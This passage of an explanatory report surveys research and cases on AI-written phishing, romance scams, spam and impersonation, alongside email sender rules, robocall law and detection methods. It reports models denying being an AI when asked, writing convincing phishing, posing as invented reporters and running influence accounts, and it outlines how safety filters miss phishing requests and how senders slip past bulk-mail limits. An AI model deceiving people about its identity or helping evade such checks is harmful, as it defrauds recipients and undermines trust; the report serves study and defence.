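*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, from May 2026, studied phishing emails based on information an agent could find. The researchers took 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five models from 2023 and 2024 write 17,916 phishing emails to the account holders, but sent none of them. Three other models graded each email on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was persuasive and whether it was personalised. They also graded 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an industry database on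 seven of those questions. They judged 33% of the real emails persuasive, compared with 78% to almost 100% of the machine-written ones, depending on which model wrote them.

These grades do not measure whether the emails persuade anyone. The judges matched two human annotators on 97.75% of 1,200 labels, but the annotators used the same written definitions, under which an email is persuasive if its request is clear and motivating. The agreement therefore shows only that models can apply the definitions as people do. The comparison also favours the machine-written emails, because the database consists of emails that somebody reported as phishing, and the most convincing phishing is the least likely to be reported.

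The researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails looked, from 1 to 5. Each person saw three phishing emails, either all machine-written or all from the database, and two harmless emails from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The machine-written phishing averaged 2.75, and the phishing from the database averaged 4.44. People who saw the machine-written phishing rated the harmless emails 3.11 on average, which was more suspicious than the phishing.

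But none of these readers were the people the emails addressed, so they could not check the personal details, most of which were false. The Instagram profiles contained about eight or nine names of people, places and organisations on average. The emails contained between 17 and 50, of which only one or two came from the person's posts. An invented friend or event makes an email seem personal to a stranger, but the recipient would know it was invented. Since wrong details made Francia and colleagues' participants suspicious, the 70 readers probably found these emails more believable than the account holders would have.

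### A week of conversation

All of these tests used single emails, but in the romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues, described in the previous section, the model had to keep up a relationship for a week. The 22 participants, who believed both of their partners were people, trusted the model more than the human operator and complied with more of its requests. The trust scores came from standard questionnaires, and chance alone would produce such a large difference in them less than 1% of the time.

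Every participant talked to both partners, so differences between participants affected both scores alike, and the small sample matters less. It still matters for the compliance figures, which would change a good deal if a handful of participants had decided differently. The participants had also agreed to talk to two strangers, whereas most people never answer the opening message of a real scam. The results therefore apply to the middle stage of a scam, when the victim is already talking. The experiment did not test whether a model is better than a person at getting a first reply.

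Gressel and colleagues also tested whether commercial models would admit to being an AI. Models from all the major vendors posed as people, and denied being an AI even when explicitly prompted to disclose it. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations. A message asking about someone's day is harmless by itself, and the harm becomes apparent only as the conversation develops.

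### From a click to a loss

After a victim clicks a phishing link, the attacker usually needs them to do something more, such as type in a password, because security software often checks links and blocks automatic downloads (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026, *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*). The study of lateral phishing recorded whether people opened the email, clicked the link and entered their login details, because people can stop at any of these points.

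To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues had to assume what share of clicks lead to a payment. They found no reliable figure for phishing, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate businesses' websites become customers, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry. In one criminal campaign where the rate was measured, the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam described in the previous section, 28 of 10,522 visitors (0.27%) tried to buy something, less than half the lowest rate they assumed. The table applies these rates to ten thousand letters at five cents each, assuming that 10% of recipients click, roughly as in Braunschweig.

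| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | Where the rate comes from | Payments | Break-even value of a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | Storm's pharmacy | about 3 | about $190 |
| 0.6% | Lowest industry rate | 6 | $83 |
| 2.35% | Median rate | about 24 | $21 |
| 7.9% | Highest industry rate | 79 | $6 |

The break-even value varies thirtyfold between the top and bottom rows, although the emails and the click rate are the same. Buying pills is a different decision from entering a password, so Storm's rate may be a poor guide to phishing. But the uncertainty about what happens after the click is much greater than the difference between the machine's emails and the hand-written ones. These figures are also of little use for judging emails that ask for an answer and contain no link, like the one Organ's agent sent to Jay, because none of the email trials measured how many people would write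 back.

Automated emails drew clicks from 54% of Heiding and colleagues' volunteers but 10% of the Braunschweig staff, a gap that reflects the people and the setting as well as the quality of the models. The Braunschweig staff had received training material and a warning that fake phishing emails would arrive in the coming weeks, which probably made them click less. The volunteers had no warning. Even the generic email drew clicks from 12% of the volunteers, compared with about 4% of the Braunschweig staff.

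Both trials also made sure that their emails got through. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let all their emails pass, and Heiding and colleagues reworked their generic email because many email programs had blocked the original. Filters would block some of a real sender's emails, and might block more of the generic ones. If so, these trials understate the advantage of personal emails over generic ones, even if they overstate how many people would click on either.

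The experiments here that measured people's reactions also used older models, none of them released in 2026. Newer models may be better at using personal details, which Czybik and colleagues found to be a weakness, but no study has yet measured the difference in click rates.

### Detection by software

Czybik and colleagues also tested the university's commercial spam filter on their emails without the exemption, and it flagged one of 3,949. They note that the emails reused the names of invented senders, so a filter could have caught more once it learned those names, though an attacker can change them.

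Language models can do better than such a filter when asked directly whether an email is suspicious. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it caught all but ten (97.25%). All ten misses were among 53 everyday phishing emails from public databases, of which it caught 81%, so it caught every one of the roughly 300 machine-written emails and the nine written by human experts. The model often gave the sender's address as its reason.

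It also flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but 18 is far too few to establish that it rarely flags legitimate mail. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. A mailbox provider would need to test a detector on many thousands of ordinary messages before using it.

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *PiMRef*, built a larger test set called SpearMail. It has 14,672 machine-written spear-phishing emails aimed at 681 people with public profiles. The researchers found that existing detectors, both commercial and academic, struggled with these emails, and designed a detector that ignores how an email is written. It works in three steps:

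1. It finds the organisation or role that the sender claims, for example the organisers of a computer-security conference.
2. It looks up which internet domains that organisation really uses for email, and compares them with the domain that the message came from.
3. It checks whether the email asks the recipient to do something, such as follow a link.

If the domain does not match and the email makes a request, the detector flags it. It caught 86.4% of the SpearMail emails and 91% to 93% of older, conventional phishing. Better writing does not help an attacker here, because it does not make a false claim any harder to look up.

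The detector wrongly flagged 0.81% of legitimate emails. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common phishing is. If 100 of every 100,000 incoming emails were phishing, the detector would catch about 86 of them and flag about 809 legitimate emails, so only about one alarm in ten would be right. In a trial on 12,289 real emails, about 90% of its alarms were right, but some of those emails came from spam feeds and decoy accounts set up to attract spam, where phishing is far more common than in an ordinary inbox.

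Model developers could instead try to block requests for deceptive messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* tested three safety filters on 1,750 requests for phishing emails. With their default settings, the filters caught 19%, 12% and 0%. After the researchers gave them a description of what such requests look like, they caught 96%, 84% and 93%. The researchers also trained a classifier, which caught 96% of the malicious requests in its test and flagged no harmless ones. But all the malicious requests were variations on 35 originals, while the harmless ones came from the Enron emails. The classifier may have learned to tell the two collections apart, and could do worse on requests from a real attacker. These filters also have no effect on someone who runs an open model on their own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did.

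Liu and colleagues designed their detector for senders who pretend to be someone else, and excluded ordinary advertising and other spam. It does not flag an attacker who has broken into a coworker's real account, because the message comes from the correct domain. It also does not flag an agent that writes under its own name from its operator's domain, because the message correctly identifies its sender.

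## 2024 and 2025: new rules for bulk senders and cloned voices

In October 2023, Google announced new requirements for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023) wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders had set up their systems so badly that attackers could hide among them. Yahoo backed the plan, and both companies began enforcing it in February 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025 for Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services. Over the same period, US regulators applied a 1991 law on automated phone calls to AI voices and brought in a rule against posing as a business or a government body.

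### What bulk senders have to do

Google's *Email sender guidelines* and Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* set nearly the same conditions. Microsoft's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders* focuses on sender authentication.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day | "Significant" volume, no published number | More than 5,000 messages a day |
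| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| One-click unsubscribe for marketing | Required | Required | Not required, though an unsubscribe link is recommended |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.3%, ideally below 0.1% | Below 0.3% | No ceiling announced |

Google adds up all the mail from one primary domain, so a company that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain for promotions is a bulk sender. A domain that reaches the threshold once keeps that status permanently, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM, not DMARC or one-click unsubscribe. The requirements cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they don't protect the work email of a journalist or professor whose employer uses Google Workspace, the company's paid service for organisations.

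All three providers accept a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain owner requests no special treatment for mail that fails the check. Spam Resource's *Cinco de Microsoft is here* (2025) notes that this policy satisfies Microsoft but does not protect the domain from forgery. A bank could meet every requirement in the table, and fraudsters could still put its address in the "From" line.

For one-click unsubscribe, the sender puts a web address in a part of the message that readers don't normally see. Gmail can then show an unsubscribe button beside the sender's name, and clicking it sends a removal request straight to the sender's server. The sender has two days to act on the request. Unsubscribing removes the recipient from only one mailing list, so it does little against an agent that writes a single letter to each person and nothing against another operator's agent.

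Google's penalties depend on which rule a sender breaks. Google may reject unauthenticated bulk mail or put it in the spam folder. A bulk sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Its later messages are also more likely to go to spam, but Google doesn't automatically reject them because of the complaint rate.

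### How many complaints it takes

Each day, Google calculates the complaint rate as the share of messages reaching the inboxes of what it calls "engaged" recipients that those recipients mark as spam. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages to Gmail users in a day and 8,000 of them count. Eight complaints would be a rate of 0.1%, and 24 would be 0.3%. If the messages were unsolicited and one in a hundred of those recipients complained, the company would get 80 complaints, far over the ceiling.

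Wanted mail can hide complaints about unwanted mail by lowering a sender's overall complaint rate. Suppose a shop sends 8,000 receipts that draw no complaints, and its marketing agent sends 400 unsolicited emails from the same domain. If 5% of the agent's recipients complain, the shop gets 20 complaints in 8,400 messages, or 0.24%. That rate misses Google's target but stays under the ceiling.

An operator can also stay under the bulk threshold by spreading the letters across many domains. Fifty domains that each send 200 letters a day send 10,000 in total, and each domain stays at 4% of the threshold. If a domain costs $10 a year, this adds well under a tenth of a cent to the cost of each letter.

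The 0.3% ceiling applies to small senders too, but it works poorly for a domain that sends 200 messages a day, because a single complaint is already 0.5%. An honest sender whose recipients complain once per thousand messages would get at least one complaint on about 18% of days, so a provider that punished every such day would punish many honest senders. Over a week, a domain with a 1% complaint rate would get about 14 complaints, compared with one or two for the honest sender. That difference is easy to see, but by then the operator may have moved to a new domain.

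Google also limits sending by IP address, so fifty domains that share a server share its quota, and it does not publish all the criteria it uses to judge senders. But many agents, like the one that wrote to Rob Pike, would stay far below these limits.

### Results and enforcement

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports figures that Google gave to Forbes. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same drop, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived that year. Valimail sells DMARC services, but it concedes that most marketers chose a policy of "none" in their hurry to comply.

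These figures measure how much mail carries a verified domain, and say little about how much of it people wanted. A spammer who sets up all three checks on his own domain improves Google's numbers. (The 75% drop that Kumaran reports is from an earlier Google requirement, introduced in 2022, that every message have some form of authentication.)

Google first used temporary errors that showed senders what to fix. In November 2025 it began increasing temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements did not change, and they were still in place in August 2026. Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* reports that, as of July 2026, Yahoo still had its 0.3% ceiling and still gave no volume threshold.

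Microsoft had planned to send non-compliant mail to the junk folder first, but switched to rejecting it about a week before its rules took effect. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* described rejection, while its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still described the junk folder as the first step.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the call used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". It urged Democrats to "save" their vote for the general election in November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then.

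Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. He had a recording made with voice-cloning software, which imitates a person's voice from samples of their speech, and hired a company to dial the voters. Lingo Telecom, a phone company, put the calls onto the public network. Recipients saw a number associated with a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, who was not involved. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals in the primary, but told Fortune (2024) that he acted alone. He also denied suppressing turnout, arguing that Biden had won easily.

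The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller number. Federal law already prohibited faking a caller number with intent to cause harm, so the FCC did not need a new law about AI. A month earlier, Lingo had agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison, and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot.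 Biden won the primary through write-in votes. Juries don't give reasons, but both arguments depended on the unusual status of that primary, so the verdict is weak evidence about how a jury would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election. The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, which is a separate civil penalty.

The voting-rights group League of Women Voters and several voters also sued Kramer and the companies. Two of the companies, Voice Broadcasting Corporation and Life Corporation, acknowledged in their settlement that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". Lingo also settled, and a court order against Kramer ended the case.

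### Consent for artificial voices

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress wrote it with recorded sales pitches in mind, and before the ruling a caller could have argued that a cloned voice able to hold a conversation was neither artificial nor prerecorded.

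The FCC's ruling on AI voices in robocalls allows them with the recipient's prior consent. JD Supra, a legal news site, points out that this stops short of a ban, although the FCC announced that it had made such voices illegal. The FCC requires written consent for telemarketing, but spoken consent is enough for most other calls, including political calls to mobile phones. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) notes that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) has exceptions, such as emergencies. Inside Global Tech (2024) explains that a company still needs consent if an employee operates the voice during the call.

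This is a much heavier burden than the email requirements. An agent that phones ten thousand strangers to sell them something needs written consent from each of them first, and phoning them is not a practical way to get it. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. At $500 per call, ten thousand calls could cost the operator $5 million, compared with $500 for ten thousand agent-written emails in the earlier worked example.

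The restriction on artificial voices does not apply to an agent that writes instead of speaking. The Act also covers calls and texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system", but the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that the term means equipment using a random or sequential number generator. An agent that looks up one person's mobile number and texts them probably falls outside that definition, although other telemarketing rules may still apply.

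The FCC's ruling appears to remain in force as of December 2026, but it now carries less weight in court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal trial judges hearing private lawsuits do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act. A judge could still agree that a cloned voice is "artificial" in the natural sense of the word. The FCC's requirement that telemarketing consent be in writing may be easier to challenge, because the Act requires only "prior express consent".

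### STIR/SHAKEN

Caller ID can be faked in the same way as the "From" line in an email, because the calling side supplies the number the recipient sees. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards, is the phone network's version of sender authentication. The FCC required large phone companies to adopt it on the internet-based parts of their networks by mid-2021, and the requirement still applies.

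When someone makes a call, their phone company attaches a digitally signed statement that contains the calling number, the number called and the time. It also grades the call:

- **A** means that the company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but has not established a right to the number.
- **C** means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

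The recipient's phone company checks the signature to confirm who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it. It can then use the grade to help decide whether to mark the call as verified, label it as likely spam or block it.

The signature proves which company graded the call, but how reliable the grade is depends on that company's checks. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls an A even though the number belonged to someone else, so the calls looked more trustworthy to other phone companies than they would have with a lower grade. The FCC's settlement required Lingo to verify its customers and their numbers before giving any more A grades.

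Another weak point is that traditional phone lines can't carry the signed statement, so a call that crosses one may arrive without it. The recipient's phone company then can't tell whether the statement is missing because the caller had something to hide or because the call crossed an older line.

A correctly graded call may still be deceptive. An operator who rents a phone number can correctly receive an A grade for every call an agent makes from it, whoever the agent claims to be and whatever voice it uses.

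### Posing as a business or a government

Since April 2024, the impersonation rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has prohibited falsely posing as a business or government body, or falsely claiming a connection with one, by phone, email or any other means. The FTC's examples include a web address that misspells a company's name and a caller who pretends to be "from the Clerk's Office" of a court. Posing as a bank from a lookalike domain breaks the rule even if the email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

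Such conduct was already illegal under the FTC Act, but the rule gave the FTC a quicker way to recover victims' money and to seek civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule remains in force. To enforce it, the FTC has to find the person responsible, who may be abroad.

The rule does not protect individuals as such. It would probably not cover the scammer who wrote to Poldrack posing as the writer David Epstein, unless a court treated Epstein as a business. In March 2024, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed extending the protection to individuals. The FTC also asked whether to hold suppliers liable if they know, or have reason to know, that someone is using their product for impersonation, and gave AI platforms as an example.

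The Epstein email would clearly violate the proposed rule. The invented publicists that Harrison Dupré found would be a harder case, since they worked for a real firm and took no real person's identity. Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024* (2024) lists a further notice on the proposal, but no final rule on impersonating individuals appears to have followed by December 2026.

According to PRIA's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams*, a petition asks the FTC to narrow its impersonation rule by requiring proof that the impersonator acted knowingly. The FTC took comments on the petition until 28 February 2025. Under the narrower rule, an operator who told an autonomous agent only to find customers, and did not know that it had begun signing its emails as another company, would have a defence that the present wording does not expressly provide.

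## 2025 and 2026: people who run AI messaging campaigns

Some operators know what their software is sending because they planned it. They include spammers, scammers, publicists, lobbyists and, in one case, university researchers. In most of their campaigns, a language model writes the messages, and a person decides roughly whom to contact and who the sender will pretend to be.

### How much spam AI writes

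*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-founded estimate of how much spam and malicious email language models write. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, a company that filters email for businesses, to study unwanted and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period, language models were writing at least 51% of spam. The figure for business email compromise, in which someone might pose as a senior colleague and ask an employee to transfer money, was 14%.

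Nobody can be sure whether a model wrote a particular email, but people almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers used these older emails to measure how often three detectors wrongly flagged human writing, and generated their own emails to measure how many the detectors caught. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release.

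A detector's raw count can be corrected for both kinds of error. If it flags a share *m* of all emails, catches a share *d* of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, the true machine-written share is

(*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 51% of spam, catches 80% of machine-written email and wrongly flags 1% of human email (the last two numbers are invented). The true share of spam written by machines is then (0.51 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 63%. The 51% estimate comes from the most precise of the three detectors. Such a detector tends to miss machine-written email more often than it wrongly flags human email, so 51% is more likely to be too low than too high. But the detector's actual false-alarm rate comes from emails written in 2022, and may be out of date if people's writing has changed.

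The estimate covers only mail that Barracuda detected, so it leaves out whatever got through. Because the 51% figure is a share, it does not show whether AI increased the amount of spam or only replaced the people who used to write it. It also concerns only the text, so it does not show that an agent chose the recipients or sent the messages.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones, but sounded no more urgent. Some were rewordings of the same message, apparently to test which versions got past filters and drew clicks.

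Fraudsters who impersonate executives may have less to gain from a model that only writes, because the email is a small part of their work. The researcher Asaf Cidon explains in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us* (2026) that they often break into a company's network first to learn about its finances and who reports to whom.

Newer figures are higher, but they cover phishing, so they don't update the estimate for spam. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, quotes the security company KnowBe4's figure that 82% of phishing emails involve language models. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that another security company, Kaseya, cites 83%, which may be the same number rounded differently. Both companies sell protection against such emails. In February 2026, Cidon said that reliable, current statistics on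 cybercrime were not publicly available because technology companies and their customers hold most of the data.

Phishing did not surge as AI took over more of the writing, at least at first. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, counted 3.8 million phishing websites in 2025, about 1% more than in 2024 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025*). The monthly count then rose to 425,808 in June 2026, which APWG says was the highest since April 2023. A count of websites cannot show whether AI caused that rise. Proofpoint, another email-security company, argues in *2026*, published in December 2026, that attackers' use of AI has been much sloppier than the warnings suggested.

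### Sales messages to 80,000 websites

AkiraBot is a program that posts advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. It copies text from a site, has an OpenAI model turn a standard outline into a message that mentions the business, and submits the result. In April 2025, SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* reported that the program had targeted more than 420,000 websites since September 2024 and had posted messages on at least 80,000 of them. It also got past the CAPTCHAs meant to keep such programs out. Because every message was different, the advertised web addresses were the easiest thing to block, but the operator kept changing them.

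The messages advertised a service that promised to raise a site's position in search results. 404 Media puts the price at about $30 a month and calls the service a scam. At an assumed fifth of a cent to write and submit each message, 80,000 messages would cost $160. The first month's fees from six new customers, or about one per 13,000 messages, would cover that.

AkiraBot gave business owners the impression that someone had looked at their website and had suggestions for it. SentinelOne suspected that the operator had invented some of the service's five-star reviews. The harm is hard to estimate because SentinelOne counted the messages submitted, not the people who read them or paid. OpenAI disabled the account key that the program used. Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

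AkiraBot is not an autonomous agent, because it follows a fixed routine and works through a list of targets that its operator supplies. But it does read about each recipient before writing, which is the step that used to make personal letters laborious.

### What AI companies find among their own users

AI companies can see how people use their models, and some publish reports on the abuse they find. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a bot on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that helped romance scammers write to their victims. OpenAI's June 2025 report described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. The jobs paid well for trivial tasks such as liking posts, but recruits later had to put in their own money to collect their earnings.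 In February 2026, OpenAI reported a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, and another scam whose operators posed as lawyers who could recover money for victims of earlier scams.

In these cases, people ran the scams and used the models mainly for drafting and translation. An earlier Anthropic report, from spring 2025, describes more automation. A firm that sold political influence ran social media accounts for over a hundred invented people. Claude decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, and wrote the comments. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, though Anthropic found no post that had spread widely.

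The reports are a poor guide to how common these campaigns are. Each company sees only how people use its own models, chooses which cases to publish, and cannot monitor anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as scammers used it to run scams.

### Invented people on Reddit

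On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there, breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The accounts' personas included a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

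According to the researchers' draft paper, 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, as did 17% of the comments written without personal information, so the personal information made almost no difference. Ordinary human commenters earned one about 3% of the time. The comparison with people is unfair, because the AI accounts could claim whatever life experience suited the argument, while an honest commenter could use only their own. The draft never went through peer review, and the researchers agreed not to publish it.

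The people on the forum believed they were arguing with other people, some of whom described traumatic experiences. Nobody documented financial harm. The forum's moderators complained that the researchers had experimented on members without their consent and damaged a place that depends on good faith. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

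The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify the study, that asking for consent would have made it impossible, and that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. This human review did not protect the recipients from deception, because the people approving the comments had designed the deception.

### Reporters who did not exist

In spring 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote on behalf of a news site called The Wire by Acutus and offered only to exchange questions and answers in writing. Johnston concludes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent and that the site had no human reporters.

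Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through a commercial AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely machine-written, 28% as partly machine-written, and three articles as human-written. The site's code is stronger evidence. The site's editing page, which any visitor could inspect, had a box for questions that the "AI interviewer" should ask and a button for generating a draft. Timestamps showed that someone typically worked through an automated reviewer's suggested corrections in 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later. The site published 42 articles that the reviewer had marked as needing revision. The code does not show whether a person or the software decided to write to Calvin.

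Acutus deceived its interviewees about who was asking the questions and its readers about who was writing the articles. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, said on LinkedIn that he had been glad to share his views with a group he took to be independent journalists. In February, Chen had also written about an article to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says the article was about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

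John Sherman, a broadcaster who warns about the dangers of AI, suffered the clearest harm. On a podcast, he made a remark about people burning down data centres. Acutus later said it had contacted his consulting firm's clients to ask whether they would keep working with the firm, and reported that one had privately said it no longer did. Acutus is the only source for that claim.

The site does not name its owner. Johnston traces it to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public-relations firm. The firm's president had shared Acutus articles online when hardly anyone else had, and much of the coverage favoured the firm's clients. One client is a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund financed largely by OpenAI's president and an OpenAI investor. Johnston infers that the fund may have been using Acutus. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* says that these connections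 are not conclusive evidence. Johnston runs a watchdog group critical of OpenAI and so has a stake in the dispute.

Obsolete reports that Leading the Future denied using or having known about the site, and pointed to an outside vendor. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI also distanced itself, and that Acutus had published nothing new since the story broke.

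### Publicists who did not exist

Harrison Dupré caught the Movchan Agency, a public-relations firm based in the UK, using fake publicists. One of them, June Barton of a firm called VectorGuideHQ, had offered Harrison Dupré an interview with the founder of a self-improvement app and followed up after getting no reply. Barton's photograph still had the watermark of a website that generates faces, and VectorGuideHQ's web address led to Movchan's site. The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 of the names it had used were invented, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026).

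In Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026), Movchan blames a fall in the reputation of the agency's own domain, probably after a change at Gmail. As a stopgap, the agency bought "pre-warmed" domains, which a vendor had already used to send enough mail to earn a good reputation. Movchan says the mailboxes came with names and pictures.

If so, a defence against spam helped to produce the fake publicists. Mailbox providers had given the agency's real identity a poor reputation, and it could buy others in good standing. But this explains the domains better than the names, since the agency could have signed the emails with its own employees' names. The dates don't fit well either. Movchan said the trouble had begun a few months earlier, but journalists found pitches from 2025 in their inboxes. The freelancer Ellen Chang found dozens, including one from October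 that proposed a meeting in Los Angeles with a founder who was attending a conference in Las Vegas.

The products and their founders were real, so the agency deceived journalists only about who was writing to them. The deception still matters when a pitch contains a false claim, because no real person has put their name to it. Some of the pitches worked, and one reportedly led to a story in the New York Post. Several clients said they had not known about the practice, which also put their reputations at risk. Movchan said it would not happen again.

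Other agencies appear to have invented the people in their stories. *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* (Waugh, 2025) describes three linked agencies that sent British journalists hundreds of apparently AI-written press releases. The agencies constantly changed email addresses to avoid being blocked. One had promoted accident-prone lottery winners. Reporters could find no trace of the winners, but the agency strongly denied that they were fictional. More than half a dozen major websites published doubtful stories from the three agencies.

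Networks that put journalists in touch with experts have this problem too. One told Press Gazette in July 2026 that it dealt with 15 or more violations a day, including invented people and AI-written answers. Some journalists, though, have told Qwoted, one of these networks, that they don't mind a real expert using ChatGPT.

### Sales outreach and flattery

Companies now sell AI outreach as a product. Artisan, for example, sells an AI sales employee and has advertised it on billboards with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Dimitri Masin, whose company Gradient Labs was one of Movchan's clients, told Tech.eu that about 70% of the unsolicited email he receives is AI-generated and comes from fake identities. That figure is his impression, and he can't be sure which senders are fake. But sales software is most likely to target chief executives of technology companies, so other people may later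 receive similar email.

A sales email can be honest about its sender, as Organ's was, and cost the recipient nothing but reading time. The emails that flatter authors are usually the start of a fraud. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* (2026), from a blog that tracks scams against writers, describes one that runs in four stages:

1. An email arrives from someone posing as a well-known literary agent, who admires the author's work or asks what the author is writing.
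2. If the author replies, the "agent" asks for the manuscript.
3. A few days later, far sooner than a real agent could have read it, the "agent" says that the manuscript has problems and recommends an editor.
4. The editor, who is the same scammer under another name, charges a large fee.

The scammer deceives the author about who is writing, whether anyone has read the book, and whether the editor is independent. In one example from August 2026, the scammer impersonated the founder of Spectrum Literary Agency from a Gmail address, which passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Authors can protect themselves by looking up the agency and writing to the address on its website.

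Another email that Writer Beware reproduces praises the author's "clarity of vision and strength of voice", which would fit almost any manuscript. Its sender claimed to be a retired agent with half a century in the business and recommended a named agent at a real agency. Authors wait a long time for attention from agents, and a scammer can exploit that without knowing much about a particular author.

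### Comments in other people's names

Public bodies ask citizens for their views before making rules, and in the United States federal agencies must consider the comments they receive. A campaign can exploit this by submitting comments in people's names without their consent. The largest known case, in 2017, involved no language models. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not consented, and one college student submitted 7.7 million in support of the rules under invented names.

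Repeated wording gave many of those comments away, but language models remove that clue. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss had an early model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health care to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received. Volunteers who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government which comments the model had written and asked it to disregard them.

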